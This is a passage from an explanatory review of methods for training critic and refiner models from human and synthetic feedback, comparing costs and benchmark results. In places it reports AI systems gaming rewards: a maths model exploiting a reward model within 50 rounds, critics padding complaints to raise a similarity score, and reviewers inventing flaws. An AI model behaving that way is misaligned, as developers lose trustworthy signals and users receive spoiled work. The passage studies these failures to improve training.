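Step 2 is the most likely error. In practice, the language model scores many solutions in one long text, so its earlier signs serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the reward model to propose error positions with high joint scores.

The F1 scores on ProcessBench were 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 for the four sets of problems, from easiest to hardest. The average was 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same language model scored each solution separately. When choosing the best of eight answers, the reward model got 60.1%, and an identical model trained on the human labels in PRM800K got 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their method may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors, but argue that this matters little for choosing answers or for reinforcement learning.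 Locating errors accurately matters more for a refiner that needs to know where to make a change.

The unsupervised reward model even had an advantage in reinforcement learning. One of the models trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learned to exploit the reward model based on human labels within 50 rounds, while training against the unsupervised one ran to completion.

### How close these methods come to human labels

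The average F1 scores suggest that rollouts have caught up with PRM800K, but the results on OlympiadBench, one of the two hardest sets in ProcessBench, are less encouraging:

| Training labels | Average F1, all four sets | OlympiadBench: first errors found | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Rollouts with SCAN | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
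| Rollouts with noise-aware learning | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Rollouts and a large judge in agreement | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% |

The model trained with SCAN finds more errors than the one trained on human labels, but it also wrongly flags errors in about half of the correct solutions. That would be a serious problem for a refiner, which might then spoil correct work. Only the consensus filter has clearly outperformed PRM800K, and it needed nearly six times as many samples and a 72-billion-parameter judge.

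PRM800K is also easier to beat than new human labels would be, because it covers only competition problems and its solutions came from a different model than those used in these experiments. None of the comparisons had people and an automatic method label the same solutions, so the results don't show which would produce the better critic.

Strong models can now find many of these errors without special training. Zhang and colleagues report that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when they asked it to check the steps, higher than any of the reward models above. A developer with access to such a model may not need rollouts to find the faulty step, but rollouts can still supply corrected solutions for training the refiner.

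## Using a model to write the critiques

For essays and research plans, a developer may have no old corrections, correct outputs or final answers to compare an attempt with. A language model can still write a critique of each attempt, usually for less than a cent, but it is hard to know which critiques to trust.

### A simple pipeline

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Give a model x and y0, and ask for a critique with an exact quotation from y0 for every complaint.
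2. Discard critiques whose quotations don't appear in y0.
3. Discard critiques that fail any other check the developer has, such as a known answer or a second model's opinion.
4. Train a critic on the rest, or have a refiner act on them and train on the complete examples (x, y0, f, y1).

For the Apollo 11 answer, a critique might quote "landed on the Moon on 24 July" and give 20 July as the right date. A program can search for the quotation, which locates the error without any human work. This second step removes critiques with invented quotations, but it would still pass a critique that quotes "left Earth on 16 July 1969" and calls this correct date wrong.

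*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to annotate summaries, programs and answers to general questions in this way. For summaries, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a one-paragraph critique, then up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones. Between 0.9% and 2.5% of the marked passages didn't appear in the text, and the researchers removed them. Annotating a program cost about a quarter of a cent, compared with about $50 for the contractor's code critique described earlier.

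They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the critiques and mark the passages. Three people checked 100 of its outputs for each task. The researchers also compared the words it marked as poor with the words GPT-4o had marked:

| | Code | Summaries | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people judged correct | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| Words marked as poor that GPT-4o had also marked | 84% | 58% | 46% |
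| GPT-4o's poor words that the trained model found | 71% | 43% | 22% |

The first row looks much better than the third because people who check existing marks may not notice missing ones. The other two rows use GPT-4o as the ground truth, so nobody measured how many real errors either model missed.

The researchers used the marks in reinforcement learning by giving each token in a good phrase a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and all others 0. A summariser trained on GPT-4o's feedback scored 0.291 for overlap with human-written summaries, and one trained on the human comments that Scheurer and colleagues had collected scored 0.286. The two sources seem about equally useful here, but the human comments described a summary's main shortcoming in writing, so these scores don't compare GPT-4o's feedback with human-marked errors.

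Two details of the prompt mattered more. Without the reasoning step, the average score on programming tests fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the 62.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning with one score per program. Marking about 70% of all tokens instead of a few phrases lowered the summary score to 0.196, because most of the extra marks fell on unimportant words.

If the final answer is known, the third step can be stricter. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had a model criticise its own maths solutions and kept only the critiques whose verdict agreed with the known answer. A critique can still be flawed when its verdict is right. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these critiques raised its average score on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, while the same amount of training on its own correct solutions raised it to 59.1%.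 A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only half a point from training on critiques. For a later stage of training, the researchers list five qualities of a useful critique: it is true, proposes a correction, locates the error, checks the work in depth, and adds new information. These would also suit a filtering prompt.

The idea of learning from a model's own criticism goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic had a model criticise its answers against written principles, revise them, and learn from the revisions. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model also replaced people in choosing the better of two answers. This second stage produces preference labels, so a refiner can learn more from the critiques of the first stage.

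### Rewarding a critique for its effect

Filtering can only select from what the critic already writes. Reinforcement learning can improve the critic itself, as it did with CriticGPT, for which OpenAI paid people to rate the critiques. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead measure what happens when a refiner uses the critique. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), works as follows:

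1. The critic writes four critiques of the same first attempt.
2. The refiner, which is the model that wrote the attempt, produces five revisions for each critique.
3. A model judge compares every revision with the first attempt.
4. Training makes the critiques with the best results more probable.

The utility of a critique c is

CU(c) = (1/M) × Σ PS(yj, y0)

where M is the number of revisions. PS is 1 if the judge prefers revision yj to the first attempt y0, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers y0. Suppose two critiques of the Apollo answer lead to these results:

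| Critique | Five revisions | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The landing was on 20 July, so the trip took four days." | 4 better, 1 tie | (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9 |
| "This could be more accurate." | 2 better, 2 ties, 1 worse | (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 |

Model judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the two results. With 8,000 first attempts, training one critic took 160,000 revisions and 320,000 comparisons.

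The training target for the new critic is

p*(c) ∝ p(c) × exp(CU(c) / β)

where p(c) is the probability that the original critic writes c, and β controls how far the new critic may move from it. With β = 0.5, the first Apollo critique becomes exp(0.3/0.5) = 1.8 times as probable relative to the second. Using the size of the difference is an advantage over methods that record only which critique was better.

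Yu and colleagues tested the critics on first attempts by five Llama models. In this table, GPT-4 judged the utility (multiplied by 100), and the last three columns show the share of correct answers after revision:

| Critic | Utility | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | | 42.1% | 17.1% | 35.8% |
| None, the refiner revises alone | 72.6 | 54.4% | 22.9% | 37.2% |
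| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 58.1% | 25.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on a judge's preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 71.0% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 76.1% | 36.9% | 41.6% |

RCO clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter critic, which then scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter critic on utility but not on maths accuracy. A judge's preferences are therefore only a rough guide to correctness.

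People's opinions of a critique also roughly predicted its effect on the revision. In 200 test cases, people preferred the RCO critic's comments 38% of the time and the preference-trained critic's 29.5% of the time, with the rest tied. They preferred the revisions based on the RCO critic's comments by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. The preference-trained critic often wrote longer analyses with vaguer advice, which may look impressive but gives the refiner less to act on.

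The researchers acknowledge that four critiques and five revisions may be too few for accurate estimates, and that sampling more would cost more. If a critique leads to a better revision 70% of the time, the standard error with five revisions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 0.2, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in the example could easily be luck. Much of this noise averages out over thousands of examples. Using two critiques with one revision each made the results only slightly worse, so a developer with a small budget can start there.

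### Weak critics and a double filter

A critic doesn't have to be as capable as the model it criticises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B to critique Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 competition maths problems. The smaller model solved 40% of these alone. With its critiques, the larger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, only two more problems. On tests of instruction following, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of this gain may come simply from having a second attempt.

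Bad critiques removed the benefit. The researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one on other attempts at the same question. With 16 attempts per science question, the strong model found the right answer at least once for 83.3% of questions, compared with 90.4% when each attempt had its own critique and 83.8% with no critiques.

They therefore filter the critiques before training on them. A critique passes only if

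(the revision is correct) × (the critique is relevant and useful) = 1

where each factor is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the Apollo answer, the filter would work like this:

| Critique | Revised landing date | Correct? | Relevant? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the landing date against the return date." | 20 July | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Add more about the crew." | 20 July | 1 | 0 | No |
| "The landing date is wrong." | 21 July | 0 | 1 | No |

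Relevance needs checking because the refiner can fix an error without help from the critique, as it did with the date in the second row. The formula doesn't require the first attempt to be wrong, so a critique can also pass when the revision just keeps a correct answer.

The next step, on-policy critique distillation, uses two copies of the strong model, and only the first is given the critique. After "It landed on the Moon on", the first copy should give "24" a lower probability than the second does. At each token of the model's own answer, training moves the second copy's probabilities towards the first's. The model then writes new answers and the weak critic comments on those, so the data stays largely on-policy. This improves the model's first attempts rather than training a refiner, but the same filter could select training examples for one.

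In instruction following, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that level. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peaks overstate the improvement because the researchers chose them using the test questions. They also report no comparison run in which the model trained without critiques. The instruction-following result is fairly convincing, but the science result could be mostly noise.

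The filter also works only when answers can be checked by a program or against an answer key. Most essays and research plans can't be checked this way, so the developer has to rely on a model judge for them.

### Vague critiques that still earn a reward

A capable refiner often improves a text whatever the critique contains. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on a creative writing benchmark, using the same first drafts and the same refiner each time:

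| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique written for a different text | +0.55 |
| The critique written for this text | +2.78 |

Even without a critique, the refiner would have made more than a third of the improvement it made with the best critiques. A reward based only on the revision gives a vague critique credit for improvement the refiner would have made anyway. Comparing several critiques of the same attempt, as RCO does, removes much of this problem, because they all benefit equally from the refiner's own ability. But a vague critique can still rank above a better one by luck, or because the refiner couldn't carry out the better one.

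The researchers' solution, TAIScore, gives a model judge the task, the first attempt, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the refiner followed it, whether that weakness improved, and whether everything still fits the original instruction. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward. If a critique criticizes flat dialogue and the revision improves only the ending, the critique should score badly even though the text is better.

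An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced the +2.78 in the table. Training on revision quality alone gave +2.11, and training on critique quality alone gave +1.90. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters gave +1.49. Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better, but the revisions hardly improved.

Critics also worked best with the refiner they had trained with. The researchers used critics to build training data for an 8-billion-parameter writer. The writer's score rose by 3.6 points with a critic trained for it and by 2.3 with one trained for a smaller model. Alternating updates to the critic and the writer added another 0.8 points. In 50 comparisons, people preferred the resulting texts 36 times and the texts from a fixed critic 5 times. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also trains a critic alongside the model it advises, and reports that the critic's advantage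 over plain re-sampling was larger late in training.

A simpler rule can also discourage generic comments. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives no reward for feedback that doesn't visibly improve the answer. This rule requires knowing the correct answer, whereas TAIScore needs only a judge.

### Trivial and invented complaints

A model asked for criticism will usually find some, even if the work is good. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. The models added requirements that nobody had stated, raised concerns about extreme inputs, predicted crashes without evidence, or treated slow code as wrong. A refiner trained on such critiques would learn to change working programs.

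In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and three AI models. GPT-5.2, the best model, made criticisms that were correct, significant and supported by evidence 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the models made more false criticisms than that reviewer. Most of these came from limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, poor tracking of long documents, and excessive criticism of minor issues.

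The rate of invented flaws varies widely between systems. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, reports a rate of about 3.6% for one system and 16.2% for another. Both figures are lower bounds, because the model that checked the flaws seldom rejected any, especially generic ones. The system with the lower rate also found 64% of the critical flaws in the papers, compared with 31% for human reviews, so a system can find more flaws without inventing more.

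A developer can reduce these problems by limiting the number of complaints and asking for the severity of each. As with inserted errors, the developer can also include correct attempts, for which the right critique is "no errors".

### Errors that the critic shares

A critic can't correct a false claim that it has learned, and rewarding critiques for their effect doesn't help if the refiner and the judge have learned it too. Suppose all three have learned that Apollo 11 landed on 24 July, and a first attempt correctly gives 20 July. The critic marks the date as wrong, the refiner changes it, and the judge prefers the revision every time, so the harmful critique gets a utility of 1.

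Adding more critics may not solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI-assisted searches for software flaws, describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously confirmed a security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist. These critics agreed with each other, not with an author, but the cause may be similar. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

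The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on what a model has learned, such as running the program or looking up the date. Using a critic from a different developer may also help, though developers often train their models on similar text.

### Critiques that become alike

Model-written critiques can also lack variety. In the study of *Nature* papers, the issues raised by pairs of AI reviewers had an overlap of 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers came from three companies. A refiner trained on such critiques would get a lot of practice on a few common complaints and little on unusual errors.

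Training critics on other models' critiques makes this worse. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested the effect with reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on official reviews from 2018 to 2023.
2. This model wrote reviews of papers submitted in 2024.
3. They trained four copies of the model further on 2024 reviews. The share of model-written reviews was 0%, 33%, 66% or 100%, and the total number stayed the same.
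4. Each copy wrote three reviews of every paper in a separate set of 2,000.

To compare reviews, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the difference between two reviews as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical reviews score 0.

| Share of model-written reviews | Average difference between reviews of the same paper | Papers rated 6 |
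|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 33.4% |
| 33% | 0.153 | 43.3% |
| 66% | 0.147 | about 40% |
| 100% | 0.142 | 40.0% |

Reviews of the same paper became steadily more alike, by 11% in total. The ratings changed most at the first step, even though two-thirds of the training reviews were still official. The models also became more lenient. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the model trained only on official reviews gave it a 5 or 6 in 54.7% of cases, and the one trained only on model-written reviews did so in 68.5%. In one example, the first model listed several weaknesses, while the second kept repeating that the novelty was limited and the results were not convincing.

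A second round of training on only model-written reviews made the effect stronger. Models trained on 33% model-written reviews in the first round then produced reviews that were 7.9% more alike than those from models trained on none. When the second round used only official reviews, there was almost no difference, so the damage from the first round seems to be reversible.

The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They took 500 papers with official reviews and had the most affected model review them too. They then fed both reviews of each paper through the model, recorded its internal activations, and averaged the differences:

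v = average of (activations for the official review − activations for the model's review)

While the model writes a new review, 0.25 × v is added to the activations in its last layer, which pushes the text towards the official style of judgement. This is called activation steering.

| | Trained on official reviews | Trained on model-written reviews | The same, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that match official ones | 74.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
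| Variety across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.132 |

Steering recovered almost half of the lost agreement but only about a fifth of the lost variety across papers. Reviews of the same paper became even more alike, perhaps because steering pushes them all in the same direction. Going back to official reviews therefore looks like the better remedy for a developer who can retrain.

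The study was limited to one small model in one field, and embeddings can reflect style as well as content, so Ho and colleagues could not show that the models stopped making valid criticisms. They also filtered the reviews mainly for format and length. Filtering them by their effect on revisions might preserve more variety, or might reduce it further by favouring the few complaints that reliably lead to better revisions.

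Human-written critiques may be losing variety too. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews of the same ICLR paper as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as model-written or model-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the study doesn't establish that language models caused the change. Still, some recent peer reviews collected as human feedback are likely to be partly synthetic, and a developer can avoid most of this problem by using reviews from before 2023.

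## Dividing a budget between human and synthetic data

Synthetic feedback is far cheaper than human feedback, but most developers can use both, so they need to decide how much to spend on each. The most direct test so far used preference labels, which people can produce much faster than critiques.

### The same money spent on people or on models

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on either human or synthetic preference labels. The two tasks were answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts.

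The human labels came from existing datasets, so the researchers estimated the cost of new ones. They divided the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset, at least $60,000, by its number of examples and settled on $1.30 per label. For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote each conversation with two possible final answers. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared the two answers 32 times, and the majority choice became the label. Each synthetic label cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the comparisons.

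| Budget | Human labels | Synthetic labels, helpfulness | Synthetic labels, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. It then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, gpt-oss-20b judged the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

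Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. Spending more made little difference for Llama and Qwen, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that additional examples stopped adding new information, since they all came from the same small generator and the same judge. A stronger generator might therefore allow further improvement.

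Human labels barely helped at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, human labels from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human labels never matched synthetic ones. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human labels and 72% with far cheaper synthetic ones. Qwen's summaries got worse at first, falling from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human labels. It took about 6,000 labels, or $7,800, to return to 41%.

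The choice of human data also mattered. Training on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, left all three models less helpful than no training did. Filtering the data by topic and by vote margin didn't fix this.

These results have two serious limitations for someone training a refiner. The labels are preferences rather than marked errors, and a model judged the outputs. The judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they labelled only 50 comparisons for each task. The judge's instructions for summaries also put brevity and clean formatting ahead of coverage. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data, which may explain part of the gap.

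### What a split of the budget buys

Suppose a developer spends a share α of the budget on human labels and the rest on synthetic ones. The ratio between the numbers of labels is

n_human / n_synthetic = α / (1 − α) × c_synthetic / c_human

where c is the cost of one label. For helpfulness, a human label costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. If 90% of the money goes to people, the ratio is 9 × 1/130, or one human label for every 14.4 synthetic ones. With $13,000, that means 9,000 human labels and 130,000 synthetic ones. Even at 99% there are still 1.3 synthetic labels for each human one.

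Banerjee and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget spent on human labels and the rest on synthetic data. Averaged over two runs, no mixture clearly beat the better of human data alone and synthetic data alone, and some did worse than both. Llama's summaries scored 52% to 56% with the mixtures, below the 59% with human labels alone.

The price difference is much larger for critiques of code. A human critique costs $50 and a synthetic one a quarter of a cent, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. A 90/10 split of $20,000 would buy 360 human critiques and 800,000 synthetic ones, far more than most projects could use. It therefore makes more sense to decide how many human critiques the project needs, and then add synthetic ones until a test shows no further improvement.

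The theoretical paper *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from the data how to split an annotation budget between correct answers and preference labels. The method is designed to produce precise statistical estimates, so it doesn't give a ratio for training a refiner.

### Learning to judge critiques from human examples

Another way to use a small human dataset is to learn from it how to judge the rest of the data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applies this idea to generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, it can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

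The researchers checked this against the human critiques in HelpSteer3. They report that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, though the rate was higher for some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34%) and a reward model with 7 billion parameters (44%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 26%. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so some may have made valid points that the annotators left out.

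The human critiques also made it much easier to judge model-written ones. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand, then had model judges assess whether each was correct. In one version of the test, the judge was given only the task and the critique. In the other, it compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique.

| Model judge | Agreement with the hand labels, without the human critique | With the human critique |
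|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The critic therefore received a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if the choice was correct and the critique was similar enough to the human one. An early similarity measure counted only how many of the human's points the critic mentioned, and the critic learned to write too many complaints. The final measure also accounted for how many of the critic's points appeared in the human critique.

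This works only where a human critique exists. The training data had 36,255 comparisons with human critiques and about 128,000 without. To cover the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the responses and the critic's text alone. They kept updating it on the comparisons with human critiques as the critic's writing changed. A version trained only once became less accurate over time.

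A critic with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks of choosing the better response, compared with 61.6% for the same model rewarded only for correct choices. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) In a test closer to refinement, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to rewrite answers and solved 87.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, with the new critic and 82.3% with the one rewarded only for choices. The scores on maths were closer, at 68.4% and 67.0% respectively.

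### EnGRICH

A single similarity score discards most of what a human critique contains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of it by turning each critique into a list of keypoints, the specific claims that a good critique of those two responses should make. They used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 comparisons with only preference labels. The training works as follows:

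1. A large language model extracts keypoints from the 12,000 human critiques.
2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such keypoints from the request and the two responses alone. It can then write them for the other 48,000 comparisons.
3. A verifier checks the critic's text against each keypoint and labels it as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The critic gets no reward for a wrong choice. For a correct one, it gets 1 plus a bonus proportional to its Keypoint-F1.

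With m matched, u missing and e incorrect keypoints,

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose response A is the faulty Apollo 11 answer, and response B has the right dates and also names the commander, Neil Armstrong. The verifier might label a critique like this:

| Keypoint | What the critique contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A gives the wrong landing date | 24 July is wrong | Matched |
| A gives the wrong length for the trip | Eight days should be four | Matched |
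| B gives the right landing date | 20 July is correct | Matched |
| A gives the right launch date | Nothing about the launch | Missing |
| B names the right commander | The commander was Buzz Aldrin | Incorrect |

The score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the critique had left out the commander instead of getting him wrong, the score would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which is useful because a refiner might act on the false statement.

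The rubric generator continues to learn while the critic trains. On the 12,000 comparisons, its keypoints should rank the critic's critiques in the same order as the human-derived keypoints. On the other 48,000, they should rank critiques that led to the correct choice above those that led to the wrong one. If all of the critic's attempts at a comparison choose the wrong response, the critic sees which keypoints one attempt missed or misstated and tries again, without being told which response is better.

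The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks that test how well a model chooses the better response. The benchmarks are not quite the same seven that Wang and colleagues used. The last row is an average of the published scores.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for correct choices only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| MetaRM method, run again by Li and colleagues | 66.2 | 67.2 |
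| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH, with keypoints used only on the 12,000 human-critiqued comparisons | Not tested | 67.4 |

EnGRICH improved on ordinary training by about 3 points for both models. MetaRM gained 0.3 points for one and lost 0.2 for the other, so its benefit may depend on the model or the data.

The critiques improved as well. With Gemma, 17% of correct choices had a flawed critique, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed the keypoint bonus. Two other language models also improved their answers more when revising with EnGRICH's critiques than with the other critics'. The researchers varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 and found that adding more consistently helped, but even the smaller sets brought gains.

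These critics compare two responses, while a refiner usually needs feedback on one. A developer could probably adapt the method by writing keypoints for a single response, since a keypoint such as "A gives the wrong landing date" is very close to a marked error.

### Why simple mixing failed

The mixtures' poor results don't seem to be due only to synthetic labels outnumbering human ones. For summaries, the mixture with 99% of the money spent on people had about 9,900 human labels and 6,700 synthetic ones, but for Llama it still did worse than 10,000 human labels alone.

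The two kinds of data may instead have taught the models different things. Summaries from models trained on the mixture averaged only 37 tokens, shorter than those from models trained on either kind alone.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar conflict. They split HelpSteer3 in half, rewarded the critic for matching the human critiques on one half, and rewarded only correct choices on the other. This worked worse than ignoring the critiques. Using MetaRM's predictions on the second half raised the average score from 53.5% to 55.5% for one model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another. Similarly, the last row of the EnGRICH table shows that applying the keypoints only to the 12,000 human-critiqued comparisons was no better than training without them.

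The successful methods apply one standard, learned from people, to every example. In a plain mixture, the model learns from two standards at once, with nothing to indicate which one applies. This is the most plausible reason for the difference in results, although the mixing experiment and the two critic experiments trained different kinds of models.

It is also unclear whether the human critiques were worth their price, because neither study compared them with other uses of the same money. Buying 12,000 critiques would cost about $20,000 at the $1.65 paid for each QA-Feedback answer, and $600,000 at $50 each. HelpSteer3 is public, so the researchers could reuse its critiques for free.

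### Sending the difficult cases to people

Human labels can also be wasted on examples that a model already labels correctly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the others:

1. A language model labels all the pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. They look for pairs in which the reward model gives the supposedly better response little or no advantage. These labels are probably wrong or hard to decide.
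4. People label some of these pairs.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times, and on the model's most reliable labels. The doubtful ones are left out.

Human labels for 6% of a dataset of chatbot conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Each of these labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a human label on a randomly chosen pair, or about 5 times as much for summaries. The experiment used human labels already in the datasets instead of collecting new ones.

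Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. The next table shows accuracy after five rounds, each with human labels for about 1% of the full dataset:

| Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels added, everything else unchanged | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels repeated four times, doubtful model labels removed | 87.7% | 83.7% |

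In the third row, the human labels were too few to outweigh the wrong labels left in the data. This failure is easier to fix than a conflict between two standards. A developer who adds 300 human critiques to 50,000 synthetic ones should give the human ones more weight and remove synthetic critiques that contradict them. Too much weight is also harmful. Xu and colleagues got worse results when they repeated the human labels eight times, probably because the reward model overfitted to them.

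Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide a much larger collection. They tested their reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked, then searched a large pool for pairs similar to the ones it found difficult. If the reward model chose the wrong response, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

where p is the probability it gave to the correct response. A confident correct answer with p = 0.9 led to one new pair, and an uncertain one with p = 0.6 led to four. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing the most similar human-labelled examples.

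The reward models from these rounds then filtered tens of millions of other pairs without further human work. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the resulting 26 million pairs, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters.

### Using human judgement to repair training data

People can also spend their time improving the answers a model learns from. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested this for tasks in which both the example answers and the human comparisons are unreliable. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

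1. Split the training examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each old answer with the new one.
4. Replace the old answer if the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the improved dataset.

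The alternative was to keep the original answers and use the comparisons for DPO. Most of the experiments used small language models to simulate unreliable people. Repairing the data worked better than DPO in all four settings, which covered maths, database queries and safe responses to instructions. DPO brought little or no improvement. The model learned the annotators' mistakes when the limits on how far it could change were weak, and couldn't unlearn the errors in the original answers when they were strong.

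Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. Crowd workers wrote 1,000 answers, spending one to two minutes on each, then made 1,000 comparisons per round for each method, at 30 to 60 seconds each. One worker mistook a "random forest", a machine-learning method, for an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. After two rounds, repairing the data again helped more than DPO, though GPT-4o judged the final answers.

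Another experiment tested whether the comparisons were needed at all, this time with small language models as the annotators. Replacing old answers with new ones without comparing them made the trained models worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

They suggest that the dataset improves as long as annotators choose the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose only the new answer is correct in 50 pairs, and only the old one is correct in 150. Annotators who are right 60% of the time will fix 30 answers and spoil 60. A developer should therefore check a sample of the new answers before starting.

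The advantage over DPO also depends on the supervision being unreliable. With good example answers and good comparisons, DPO worked well and repair was unnecessary. Ye and colleagues didn't train refiners, but their method could remove errors that annotators left in y1. An annotator could compare y1 with a new revision, which takes much less time than writing a correction.

### An order of spending

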